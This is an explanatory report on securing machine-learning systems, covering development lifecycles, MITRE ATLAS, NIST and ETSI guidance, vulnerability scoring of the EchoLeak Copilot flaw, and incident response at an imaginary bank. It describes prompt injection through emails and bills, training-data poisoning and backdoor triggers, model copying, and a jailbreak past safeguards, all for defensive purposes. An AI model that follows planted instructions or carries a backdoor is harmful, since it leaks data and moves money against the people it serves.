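Surveys also support the case for economy, because they show people worrying more about ordinary security and careless staff than about attacks on models. Markovic reports, for example, that security teams in the O'Reilly survey worried more about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI phishing and other attacks. Zeltser agrees that turning to existing tools first makes sense. Mink and colleagues don't tell companies to install particular defences either, partly because nobody knows whether current defences will withstand future attacks.

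But to judge whether a defence is worth its cost, a team has to compare that cost with the expected loss from attacks, and the 2023 participants had rarely done so. To estimate p, a team needs to know how often people attack its models, and none of the 21 participants monitored for attacks. The engineer and the bank manager dismissed threats because of mistaken beliefs, not low estimates, so they may have made the cheaper choice only by luck. The small number of reported attacks is also weak evidence that attacks are rare, because it comes largely from people who don't look for them.

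Leaving a defence unused may make financial sense for the company but harm other people. If a debt collector uses the loan model to learn who has missed payments, the customers suffer most of the harm. Unless the bank has to compensate them or pay a fine, L includes only a small part of the damage, so the bank will do too little if it follows the formula.

The need to economise doesn't explain why organisations skip basic measures either. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that 60% of organisations keep a register of approved AI tools, but only 21% keep a dedicated inventory of "non-human identities", the accounts and credentials that belong to software, including agents. Only 14% include these identities in their regular access reviews. Such reviews are ordinary security work, so a team that puts ordinary security first should be doing them.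 Some of these organisations may have few agents, but 74% of the AI environments IANS covered take in data from outside sources, which is how planted instructions arrive.

Security chiefs' own ratings don't settle the dispute. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an IANS survey of 113 security chiefs. Those with mature AI security programmes rated their current risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those with immature ones. The gap could mean that defences work, but it could also arise because optimistic chiefs rate both their programmes and their risk favourably.

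To show that teams neglected defences, researchers would need evidence that attacks on undefended models cost more than the missing defences would, and that the teams had never considered such attacks. Mink and colleagues provide evidence for the second point but have no figures on losses. To show that teams were economising, researchers would need records of teams that estimated the risk, decided against a defence and spent the money on a more likely threat. The popularity of general-purpose tools does not show this, because a team that had never thought about attacks on models would also use those tools.

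One study could test both explanations. Researchers could choose organisations at random, ask each team which attacks it had considered and why it had rejected any defences, and then monitor the models for a year at no charge. If there were few attacks, leaving defences unused would look economical, at least in its results. Frequent and costly attacks that the teams had never considered would suggest neglect. Researchers could also offer some teams a free defence that doesn't affect accuracy. If those teams still didn't use it, cost could not be the main reason, and it would be more likely that they lacked time or had nobody responsible for defences.

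On present evidence, cost and lost accuracy explain well why teams leave some defences unused, but they don't explain well why teams lack assigned owners, access reviews and monitoring. Mink and colleagues recommend lightweight monitoring as a first step because it has little or no effect on the model's performance. The imaginary bank could start by having one named person check each week for accounts that send unusually many queries to the loan model. These checks could reveal an attempt to copy the model, though probably not membership inference. If a year of checks finds no attempt to copy it, the bank will have a much better reason than it has now to go without a more expensive defence against copying.

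## How threats to machine learning enter design, testing and release

A weekly check on who uses the loan model helps only if someone keeps doing it. Software companies had the same difficulty keeping up work on ordinary security flaws, and many adopted a security development lifecycle to make such tasks routine. The lifecycle needs some adjustment for machine learning because it began as a response to mistakes in code.

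### From Code Red to a routine

In July 2001, a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server software. It exploited a one-line error in a component that ran by default. The error allowed a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more data than a program has room for and the excess overwrites other parts of memory. In January 2002, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and paired its developers with security experts. Siva Kumar and colleagues trace the lifecycle to this collaboration. The lifecycle became a formal process in 2004, according to *Microsoft Broadens Secure Software Development Initiative* (Mackie, 2024).

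A team using the lifecycle writes a threat model during design, follows coding rules and runs automated checks during development, and tries to break the product before release. By 2020, 122 organisations had adopted some form of the lifecycle, including Google, IBM and Netflix.

Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91% from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005. The lifecycle probably contributed to both drops, especially the second. But Microsoft changed much else between those versions, and the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard outsiders look for them. The figures also don't measure how many attacks succeeded.

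### What changes when the product is a model

Microsoft could fix the flaw behind Code Red by correcting one line of code, but a model that approves bad loans can't be fixed this way because its behaviour comes from its training data. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of an attacker who poisons a login model so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle. Anyone with the picture could then log in, and a review of the login code would find nothing wrong.

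In the NIST publication *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) point out that teams can track changes to the code that defines a model as they would any other code. But the model's weights exist only after training, and nobody can fully trace how they came about. Booth and colleagues advise teams to record which parts of a model the process does not cover.

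Test results are also less certain for models than for conventional programs. A conventional program that rejects a malformed file once will normally reject it again, but a model may fail the same test only occasionally, so a team has to decide how many failures to tolerate.

Retraining then changes the product even if nobody edits the code. If the imaginary bank retrains its fraud model every week and each security review takes two days, the reviews take 104 working days a year. Booth and colleagues therefore want automated tools to do most of the reviewing. If the model comes from an outside supplier, the bank may not choose when the product changes.

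### Eight gaps, six years later

In their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues reviewed the lifecycle and listed what it lacked for machine learning. The first five gaps in the table concern development, and the other three concern deployment.

| Gap in 2020 | Available in 2026 | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of attacks | MITRE ATLAS | No estimate of how often each attack happens |
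| Secure coding guidance | Advice from NIST, ETSI and Google | More about what to do than how |
| Static and dynamic analysis | Scanners for model files, test tools such as ART and garak | Backdoors in a downloaded model's weights |
| Logging | NIST and ETSI both call for it | Neither lists the events that reveal each attack |
| Monitoring | Detectors for prompt injection | Too many false alarms |
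| Automated tests in the release pipeline | Test tools that run from a command line | NIST and ETSI set no pass marks |
| Red teaming | Specialist teams, tools and courses | Most security chiefs in one survey had not tested their AI systems |
| Transparency centres | File fingerprints and records of data sources | Buyers still cannot read a model as they can read code |

In 2020, TensorFlow was the only popular machine learning toolkit with consolidated security guidance, most of it about ordinary attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggested that coding rules should depend on what is at stake. For example, an outdated random number function is acceptable for numbering the processes on a computer but not for generating secrets. Booth and colleagues now recommend that developers log and check every input and output, and encode them so that they cannot run as code. They were considering adding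 implementation examples to a later version. Curry and Chuvakin (2025) report that Google's customers also wanted more detail. They responded with *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, a technical guide for that one company's cloud.

Static analysis examines a program without running it, and dynamic analysis examines it while it runs. For models, dynamic analysis has advanced more. The 2020 paper expressed the hope that test tools would come to cover model stealing, model inversion and membership inference, and ART now covers all three. For static analysis, Booth and colleagues give high priority to scanning all models for backdoors, but a team that marks this as done may have checked only for malicious code in the file.

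Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed that teams test their logging by carrying out the attacks that worry them most, then checking whether they can trace each one in the logs. The bank could copy its own loan model with 1,150 queries and ask an analyst to find the attack. The researchers also wanted analysts to share detection rules in a common format, as analysts already do for ordinary attacks using a format called Sigma. Rules about models may be harder to share, since 1,150 queries an hour would be suspicious on the bank's web page but normal from a price comparison site.

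Kaspersky and Huawei have opened transparency centres, secure facilities where outsiders can inspect their source code. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted future centres to provide assurance about machine learning platforms, cloud services and the models inside devices such as phones. Visitors could learn little from reading a model's weights, so they would also need to test the model. File fingerprints and records of data sources are a limited substitute, because the buyer still has to trust the supplier about how the model behaves.

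### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods intruders use against ordinary computer systems. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted it to include attacks on machine learning models, so that analysts could look up both kinds of attack in one place. MITRE (2021) instead built a companion catalogue called ATLAS, which it launched as a website in June 2021.

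A tactic in ATLAS is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Case studies describe particular attacks and the techniques used in them. Most tactics come from ATT&CK, but two are unique to ATLAS, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. AI Model Access covers the attacker's level of access to a model, from sending queries to holding the weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

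Suppose a fraud ring opens an account at the imaginary bank, queries the fraud model, trains a copy of it, uses the copy to find a payment that passes, and then submits that payment. An analyst who thinks only about networks and machines might see a new customer and a payment. ATLAS gives the analyst names for training the copy and finding the payment, and a reason to look for the queries.

The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the figures for September 2025, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives those for November 2025, and CyberDefenders gives those for May 2026.

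| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | – | – |
| May 2026 | 16 | About 101 | About 69 | – |

EC-Council, a training organisation, counts 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations in ATLAS. It seems to count sub-techniques as techniques, so its total matches the May total. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so the current release is probably larger.

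This growth does not show that attacks became more common. Cunningham and Dotter attribute more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to a project with 16 contributing companies, five of them banks. More people were documenting attacks, and they probably documented the ones that concerned them.

Since September 2025, ATLAS has also recorded how much evidence there is for each technique. It labels a technique "Feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. A team that doubts whether real attackers use the methods in research papers can filter the catalogue by these labels. But the labels don't measure how much damage an attack would do at a particular company, and a technique that victims rarely notice or report may look less mature than it is.

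In February 2026, MITRE used ATLAS to investigate attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The investigators matched the attackers' steps to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the sequences and looked for techniques that attackers relied on repeatedly. Blocking one of these techniques can stop several attacks, so this is a more practical way to use the catalogue than working through 101 techniques in turn.

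The October 2026 release of ATT&CK added techniques that focus on AI as well as techniques that use it, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), so Siva Kumar and colleagues may yet get the single catalogue they asked for.

The software consultancy Thoughtworks writes in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality. The claim is based on the consultancy's experience, not on measurement. Thoughtworks lists ATLAS under "Assess" and does not recommend that every team adopt it.

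### What the official and company guidance asks for

NIST published the guidance by Booth and colleagues in final form in July 2024. Organisations outside the US government can choose whether to follow it. It covers developing models and integrating them into other software, but not deploying or operating them.

The European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in December 2025. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models and data. An organisation that claims to meet the standard must do everything marked "shall", while "should" marks a recommendation. This wording does not make the standard law, and the Estonian standards body, EVS, lists no directive or regulation behind it.

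In February 2026, Microsoft announced a version of its Security Development Lifecycle for AI and promised detailed guidance on six topics in the coming months. In the announcement, Microsoft describes its own practice and encourages other companies to do something similar.

| Task | NIST | ETSI | Microsoft's six topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | High priority | Required | Included |
| Checks on training data | High priority | Required | Not included |
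| No more access than necessary | High priority | Required | Included, for agents |
| Tests before release | High priority | Required, with independent testers recommended | Not included |
| Tests after changes | Recommended after retraining or new data sources | Recommended after major updates | Not included |
| Logging | High priority | Required, with analysis of the logs recommended | Included, as "observability" |
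| Stopping or restoring a system | High priority | Recovery plan required | Included, as shutdown mechanisms |

Microsoft may well cover the missing tasks elsewhere, since its older lifecycle includes testing and its red team tests AI products. The difference between requirements and recommendations in the ETSI standard matters more. To comply, a company must keep logs, but nobody has to read them. It must also review the threats whenever someone changes a setting, but new security tests after a major update are recommended, not required.

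Google introduced its Secure AI Framework in 2023 and organises it by risk. Google (2025) divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, then maps 15 risks to the places where they arise and the controls that reduce them, such as input and output validation. This suits a team that already knows which risks concern it. A project manager who needs a list of tasks for each stage would find NIST or ETSI easier to use.

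NIST is also working on newer guidance. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) released a preliminary draft of a profile that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The comment period ended in January 2026, and NIST was still reviewing comments when it last updated its page *Cyber SI Profile*. A second project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, will select security controls for five uses of AI, including assistants and agents. NIST renamed both projects after a September 2026 presidential order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The second project has so far produced a concept paper and an outline for predictive models. A company that wants finished NIST guidance on secure AI development should therefore still use the 2024 publication.

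None of these documents is a law, but a contract can make their contents binding. Booth and colleagues suggest that a buyer and a supplier agree in writing who is responsible for each task. Laws may impose separate duties. For instance, a developer under the ETSI standard can also be a "provider" under the EU's AI Act, and meeting a voluntary standard does not by itself satisfy the Act.

The guidance also leaves each organisation to rank risks itself. Booth and colleagues advise weighing risk, cost and feasibility. They rate 21 of their 48 tasks as high priority, which is too many for the ratings to settle a disagreement just before a release.

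### Releasing a document assistant

The imaginary bank wants an assistant that summarises loan applicants' documents for its loan officers. The bank takes a model from a supplier and trains it further on 8,000 old questions and answers. In the first design, the assistant can search all customer files and send emails.

The team starts with a threat model. Applicants are the most likely attackers, because they write or upload the documents and benefit from a flattering summary. The team also includes harm that could happen without an attacker, and estimates the yearly loss from each risk. The figures are invented.

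| Risk | Cases a year | Share that do harm | Loss each | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the assistant email a customer's file to an outsider | 10 | 20% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Planted text makes a summary leave out debts | 50 | 15% | $20,000 | $150,000 |
| An officer uses the assistant to read a forbidden file | 20 | 50% | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| A summary gets a figure wrong without an attack | 40,000 | 0.5% | $100 | $20,000 |
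| Someone tampers with the training examples | 0.05 | 50% | $600,000 | $15,000 |
| The assistant is rude to an officer | 40,000 | 0.1% | $20 | $800 |

Before testing begins, the bank decides that any risk above $50,000 a year blocks the release. A named manager must accept risks between $10,000 and $50,000 in writing, and smaller risks go on the ordinary bug list. Setting these limits early makes them harder to change close to launch.

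The team removes the assistant's email function, so officers have to send messages themselves. The assistant can also read only the file the officer has open, and it does so with the officer's permissions. An officer might still forward a bad draft without reading it, so the team puts the remaining risk of a leak at $5,000. The largest risk no longer blocks the release, and the risk of officers reading forbidden files falls almost to zero.

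**Data checks.** The team removes names and account numbers from the 8,000 training examples and reads 300 of them, chosen at random. If none shows signs of tampering, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the examples have been altered in a way a reader would notice. Nearly 80 examples could still have been altered, which could be enough for a backdoor, so the team also has a program compare every example with the bank's original records. This catches changes made after the originals were recorded, but not answers that were already wrong in them.

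**Pass marks.** The ranking shows which tests need a strict pass mark. The highest failure rate that the bank can tolerate is

yearly limit / (cases a year × loss each).

For hidden debts, this rate is $50,000 / (50 × $20,000), or 5%. For wrong figures, it is $50,000 / (40,000 × $100), or 1.25%. The pass marks have to be lower than these rates because a bad system can pass by chance. With 300 test documents, the team allows at most eight failures (2.7%), so a system that really failed 5% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of passing.

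| Test | Pass mark | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text hides debts | At most 8 of 300 | 31 | 6 |
| Wrong figures | At most 6 of 1,000 | 5 | 4 |
| Access to forbidden files | 0 of 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Rude answers | None set | 2 of 1,000 | 2 of 1,000 |

The first run blocks the release because, at 31 failures in 300, hidden debts would cost about $103,000 a year. The rude answers would cost about $1,600 a year, so they do not delay the release, though they may attract more attention in a meeting. The team changes the software to take debts from a credit register instead of the applicant's documents, and it then passes the second run.

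The second run has to use new documents, or the team might fix only the examples it has seen. Repeated retesting also gives a system more chances to pass by luck. A system with a true failure rate of 5% would have a 29% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. Testers should also spend some time inventing attacks specific to this assistant.

The decision depends heavily on the guess that 50 applicants a year will plant text. If the team had guessed ten, the first version's expected loss would have been about $21,000, and a manager could have approved it. The bank should record this guess and compare it with the logs after release.

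Three risks remain above $10,000: hidden debts ($20,000), wrong figures ($16,000) and tampering ($15,000). The head of lending accepts them in writing because the lending department would bear the losses. A security reviewer who did not design the assistant confirms the access limits and test results. Booth and colleagues recommend this kind of independent review for the design.

**Conditions for retesting.** The bank attaches these to the approval:

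- Retraining or a new data source: repeat the data checks and all tests.
- A new model version from the supplier: repeat all tests, and keep the old version in use until they pass.
- A new tool or permission: revise the threat model first, then repeat all tests.
- Changed instructions to the model: repeat the tests for hidden debts and wrong figures.
- Three months without a change: repeat the test for hidden debts with new attacks.

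If someone later asks to restore the email function, the third condition applies and the $200,000 risk returns to the top of the list. Without that condition, the change might look like a small convenience that needs no security review.

### Whether the process prevents incidents

The case for using these processes in machine learning rests mainly on expert opinion. Booth and colleagues drew on specialists from industry and government, and write that their practices "should help" reduce vulnerabilities. ETSI's standard builds on earlier British and American guidance, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Neither Booth and colleagues' publication nor ETSI's standard compares incidents at organisations that follow it with incidents elsewhere, and Microsoft's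 announcement gives no such figures.

Microsoft's figures for Windows and SQL Server offer some indirect support, mainly for the parts of an AI system that are ordinary software, such as the document assistant's permissions. They are less relevant to evasion or prompt injection, because developers can usually only make those attacks less likely to succeed, whereas they can fix a buffer overflow completely.

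A company with many AI products could introduce the process to them in random order and compare products that already use it with those still waiting. But incidents may be too rare for one company to detect a difference. If 5% of products had an incident each year and the process halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so several companies would have to pool their data.

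Counting flaws would be easier than counting attacks. If an independent red team found a serious flaw in 60% of products without the process and 30% of those with it, about 42 products in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Like Microsoft's old figures, the result would show whether the process reduces flaws, but not how many attacks it prevents.

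## How flaws are scored and attacks are handled after release

Some flaws get past any release test, so the imaginary bank also needs to judge how serious each flaw is, respond to attacks and repair its models. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues listed four gaps that concern systems under attack, besides the eight that concern development and deployment.

| Gap in 2020 | In ordinary software | Why a model makes it harder | Available in 2026 |
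|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and scoring flaws | Each flaw gets a public number and a severity score | The harm depends on the model's data and tools | Public numbers for flaws in AI products, scales from Microsoft and OWASP |
| Response plans | Staff disconnect infected machines | Other systems rely on the model's answers | Guides from industry groups |
| Forensics | Staff examine the machine for the cause | The cause may be a training record or a sentence in an email | Advice on what to log |
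| Repair | The maker corrects the code | The fault may have no line of code to correct | Filters, fewer permissions, older versions, retraining |

### Which version has the flaw

CVE, the public list of software flaws, gives each flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same problem. These numbers are most useful when a flaw belongs to a particular version of a product. For example, Microsoft fixed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents, in version 1.39.4 for Python and version 1.71.0 for .NET, according to PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)*. A company that uses the toolkit can check its version and install the update.

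Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files, runs on Microsoft's own servers. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, a flaw that let outsiders obtain data through Copilot. Its record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) has no version number and is labeled "exclusively hosted service". Customers had nothing to scan for or install. The same was true of three Copilot flaws that Microsoft repaired in May 2026, according to PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday (CVE-2026-26129, CVE-2026-26164, CVE-2026-33111)*. Having Microsoft make the repairs saves customers work, but they still need logs to find out whether anyone exploited a flaw before Microsoft repaired it.

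### One leak with two scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns ratings of a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or more are "critical". Researchers at Aim Labs found EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*. To exploit it, an attacker only had to send an email containing instructions. When an employee later asked Copilot a routine question, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow the instructions, even if nobody had opened the email.

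Microsoft and NIST both scored the flaw under CVSS version 3.1, which uses eight ratings. The list of ratings is called the flaw's vector.

| Rating | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network |
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | Low |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None | None |
| Action needed from a user | None | None |
| Scope (whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component) | Changed | Unchanged |
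| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| Score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

Each rating stands for a fixed number. The first four give the exploitability, which is the same for both:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

In NIST's version, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The sum is 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5. Microsoft's impact is 4.72, and a changed scope also multiplies the sum by 1.08:

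1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.3.

NIST's score would rise to 8.6 if only the scope rating changed, and to 8.2 if only the integrity rating changed. The score would reach "critical" only if both changed.

The record gives no reasons for either choice. Scope is hard to judge for an assistant like Copilot, which reads emails and files that belong to other programs, because it isn't obvious where the flawed component ends. The rating for user action is also debatable, since an employee had to ask Copilot a question. If that counted as user action, Microsoft's score would fall to 8.2 and NIST's to 6.5, each one band lower. CVSS 4.0 replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and to other systems, which suits agents better.

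Differences of this size also occur with ordinary software. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) compares the two organisations' ratings for 40 Microsoft flaws. They agreed on 263 of 320 ratings (82.2%) and differed on an average of 1.4 per flaw, compared with two for EchoLeak.

A flaw's score is also a poor guide to its current danger. In November 2026, GCVE still listed an estimated 7.2% chance that someone would exploit EchoLeak within 30 days, higher than for 94% of flaws, even though Microsoft had already repaired the service.

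### Privacy, integrity and harmful output

CVSS measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A chatbot that insults a customer damages none of these, so the insult scores 0. Intigriti, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, considers CVSS right for many AI security problems but not for AI safety. It thinks AI safety needs an approach specific to each customer.

Microsoft's own classification for AI systems rates leaks that need no action from the victim as critical, so EchoLeak is critical whichever CVSS score is right. The same rule applies to evasion. Microsoft's scale and CVSS can give different ratings. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists a later Copilot leak as high on CVSS but critical on Microsoft's scale.

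For attackers who extract information through a model's answers, Microsoft bases the severity on how confidential that information is.

| What the attacker learns | Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's design or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| A whole training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A sensitive fact about someone in the training data | Important | Moderate | Low |
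| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |

This ranking seems to protect a model's owner better than the people in its data. Membership inference that reveals which customers had missed payments, as in the earlier example, would be rated moderate at most, while model theft could be rated critical. The rating affects repairs because Microsoft always prioritizes fixing flaws rated important or critical.

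Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) as a vulnerability, though OWASP's 2026 list ranks hidden context exposure eighth. Microsoft's rating tables have no row for poisoning or backdoors, but it can rate these at its discretion.

Microsoft decides only whether a report of harmful content is in scope, based partly on how detailed the model's answer is and whether the information was already available. Reports of child sexual abuse material must go through a separate channel because the security team cannot accept them.

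Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). The level depends on how much capability the attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover the jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). A jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or makes a harmful task much easier, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The same jailbreak can therefore become less severe as other tools improve, whereas a CVSS base score stays the same.

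### A higher score for agents

OWASP's scoring system for agents, AIVSS, starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. Assessors give ten features, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, a value of 0, 0.5 or 1 each. In version 0.8, the final score is

(B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M,

where B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten values. T is 0.5 for a theoretical flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it and 1 if attackers are doing so. M is 1 if protection is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial and 0.67 if it is strong.

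In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the aims of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the scores for the assistant's features total 6.5. This adds 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 points, which raises the overall score to 7.1, or high. When most of a score comes from the agent's features, OWASP recommends prioritizing restrictions on the agent over patching the flaw. If developers halved the feature total by cutting the assistant's memory and freedom to act, the overall score would drop to 4.6.

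That advice makes sense when nobody can remove the flaw completely, as with prompt injection. When a patch removes the flaw, nothing is left to amplify, but the formula would still give 6.3 for a flaw with a CVSS score of zero.

The AIVSS formula also pushes scores together at the top. Of ten examples that OWASP works through, CVSS rates three as critical, three as high, three as medium and one as low, while AIVSS rates seven as critical and three as high. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equal, so AIVSS would not help a team with those seven critical flaws decide which to fix first.

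Strong protection has the opposite effect, limiting every score to 6.7, which is medium, even for a flaw that CVSS rates at 10. OWASP says the value of 0.67 is provisional and rests on agreement among the designers, not on measurements. A team could use AIVSS to see which features of an agent make a flaw worse, but the scores are not yet a sound basis for repair deadlines. EchoLeak's published scores can't be used in the formula because they use CVSS 3.1.

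### Deciding who can switch off a model

Response teams for ordinary software find out how far an attack has spread and then isolate the affected machines. The consultancy RockCyber considers the US government's playbook for federal agencies a good starting point, but warns that an attack on an AI agent may leave "no login to disable and no host to reimage". Taking a model offline can also interrupt other services. If a bank's payment system needs a fraud score for every payment, switching off the fraud model stops all payments.

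The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, released its response guidance in November 2025 because existing plans did not cover attacks such as poisoning and prompt injection, as OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) explains. The coalition's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts NIST's general guidance on incident response and adds sample playbooks for six attacks. It also covers drift, bias and harmful output, so a team can start responding before it knows whether an attacker was involved.

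The framework also suggests who should make decisions. An incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, machine learning engineers carry it out, legal staff advise, and communications staff are kept informed. The bank should assign these roles before an attack, because an engineer who needs a manager's permission at 3 a.m. may lose hours.

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff who know little about generative AI. It gives separate advice for attacks on a company's own system, its supply chain and an outside model provider. A company that rents a model can't inspect or retrain the weights, so it needs a contact at the provider who will answer during an attack.

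### When the fraud model is poisoned

Suppose the bank retrains its fraud model every week. In June, staff notice losses on payments with an unusual pattern, though the model's overall accuracy has not changed. They trace the pattern to 40 accounts, opened in March, that had made hundreds of harmless payments of the same kind.

The bank first stops the next retraining, which could add more of the attacker's data. It has staff review payments that match the pattern and replaces the model with an earlier version. That version has to predate the first planted payments, not just the first losses. The February version is unaffected by these accounts, but it was not trained on frauds that have appeared since then.

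Before anyone deletes records or retrains, the bank saves the suspect model, its training data and settings, and the logs of its inputs and answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked in 2020 which of these to examine for each kind of attack, and the answer still depends on the system. Here the bank can test its suspicion by training new models with and without the 40 accounts. It needs several of each because training involves chance. If five models trained with the accounts miss 60% to 70% of the fraudulent payments in the pattern, and five trained without them miss 5% to 10%, the accounts are very likely the cause. The test would not identify the attacker, who may have opened the accounts with stolen identities.

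To recover, the bank removes the planted records, looks for similar ones and retrains. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends retraining from a trusted starting point and checking performance, robustness and fairness before the model returns to full use. The bank also has to review payments that the poisoned model approved, because replacing the model doesn't recover the money.

### When a bill misleads the chat assistant

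Suppose instead that a customer asks the chat assistant to pay a bill, and hidden text in the bill makes the assistant send $900 to a stranger. The bank will probably learn of this from the customer. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that when an attacker manipulates a chatbot into revealing someone's data, network monitoring shows only another successful request. A payment through the assistant's normal tool would look just as ordinary.

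The bank can disable the payment tool within minutes while letting the assistant keep answering questions about balances. It then blocks the recipient, searches for the same text in other customers' bills and clears any copy from the assistant's long-term memory. If a copy stayed there, the attack could resume as soon as the bank restored the tool.

To investigate an attack on an AI assistant, a team needs the prompts, the tool calls and the documents the assistant retrieved. Without logs of these, it can be hard to prove what data the attacker reached or what the assistant did, according to guidance from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body. OWASP's *2. Input threats* also recommends recording the model version and its output. In June 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for reconstructing events in Copilot and its Azure AI services, according to TechInformed,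 but a company with its own assistant has to work out equivalent steps itself.

Microsoft warns in *Incident response for AI* that replaying the conversation may not reproduce the payment or prove that a repair worked. If the hidden text succeeds in 20% of attempts, ten replays have an 11% chance of producing no payment. The bank should therefore rely on the original logs and use replays only to estimate how often the attack works.

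This attack did not change the model's weights, so recovery doesn't require retraining. The bank could restore the payment tool with the limits on recipients described earlier.

### Choosing a repair

The times in the table are rough estimates for a company like the bank.

| Repair | Time | Main cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a tool or permission | Minutes | Customers lose a function | Anything the system can still read or do |
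| Return to an earlier version | Minutes to hours, if the bank kept one | Recent improvements | Flaws that the earlier version also had |
| Filter the attack | Hours to days | Blocked harmless requests | Attacks worded differently |
| Retrain | Days to weeks | Computing, clean data and staff time | Poisoned records that nobody found |

The fastest repairs are usually temporary, so the bank may need several. For the misleading bill, it would withdraw the tool first and add a filter later. For the poisoned model, a filter on the known pattern would give it time to retrain the model, but the filter wouldn't help if the attacker had planted a second pattern.

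Companies have also taken whole systems offline. Microsoft suspended Tay, but Siva Kumar and colleagues note that suspension may not be possible for models that run on customers' devices. Anthropic temporarily suspended Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards, then brought it back with a new filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use that method, according to ThreatCluster. The filter let Anthropic restore the service without waiting for a new model. But if attempts get past the filter at random, an attacker who tries a few hundred times will probably succeed.

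Teams need to test a repaired model for both the original flaw and its ordinary performance. Suppose criminals attempt $10 million of fraud a year against a bank, and its fraud model stops 90% of it. Retraining removes a planted pattern that cost the bank $200,000 a year, but the new model stops only 87% of other fraud. The bank then loses an extra $300,000 a year, which is more than the flaw cost. Having staff review payments with that pattern might be cheaper than retraining.

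A model can also perform well and still have the flaw. Siva Kumar and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily confirm a repair, because inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. The bank should test the original attack, new variations of it and every attack that its earlier repairs were meant to stop. Testing the old attacks matters most when the bank returns to an earlier version of the model, which may lack later repairs.

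### Evidence on readiness

Few published figures measure how well organisations can respond to attacks on AI. In the 2020 interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues, most organisations said they lacked the right tools. Security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on machine learning systems, but the study gave no separate count for this.

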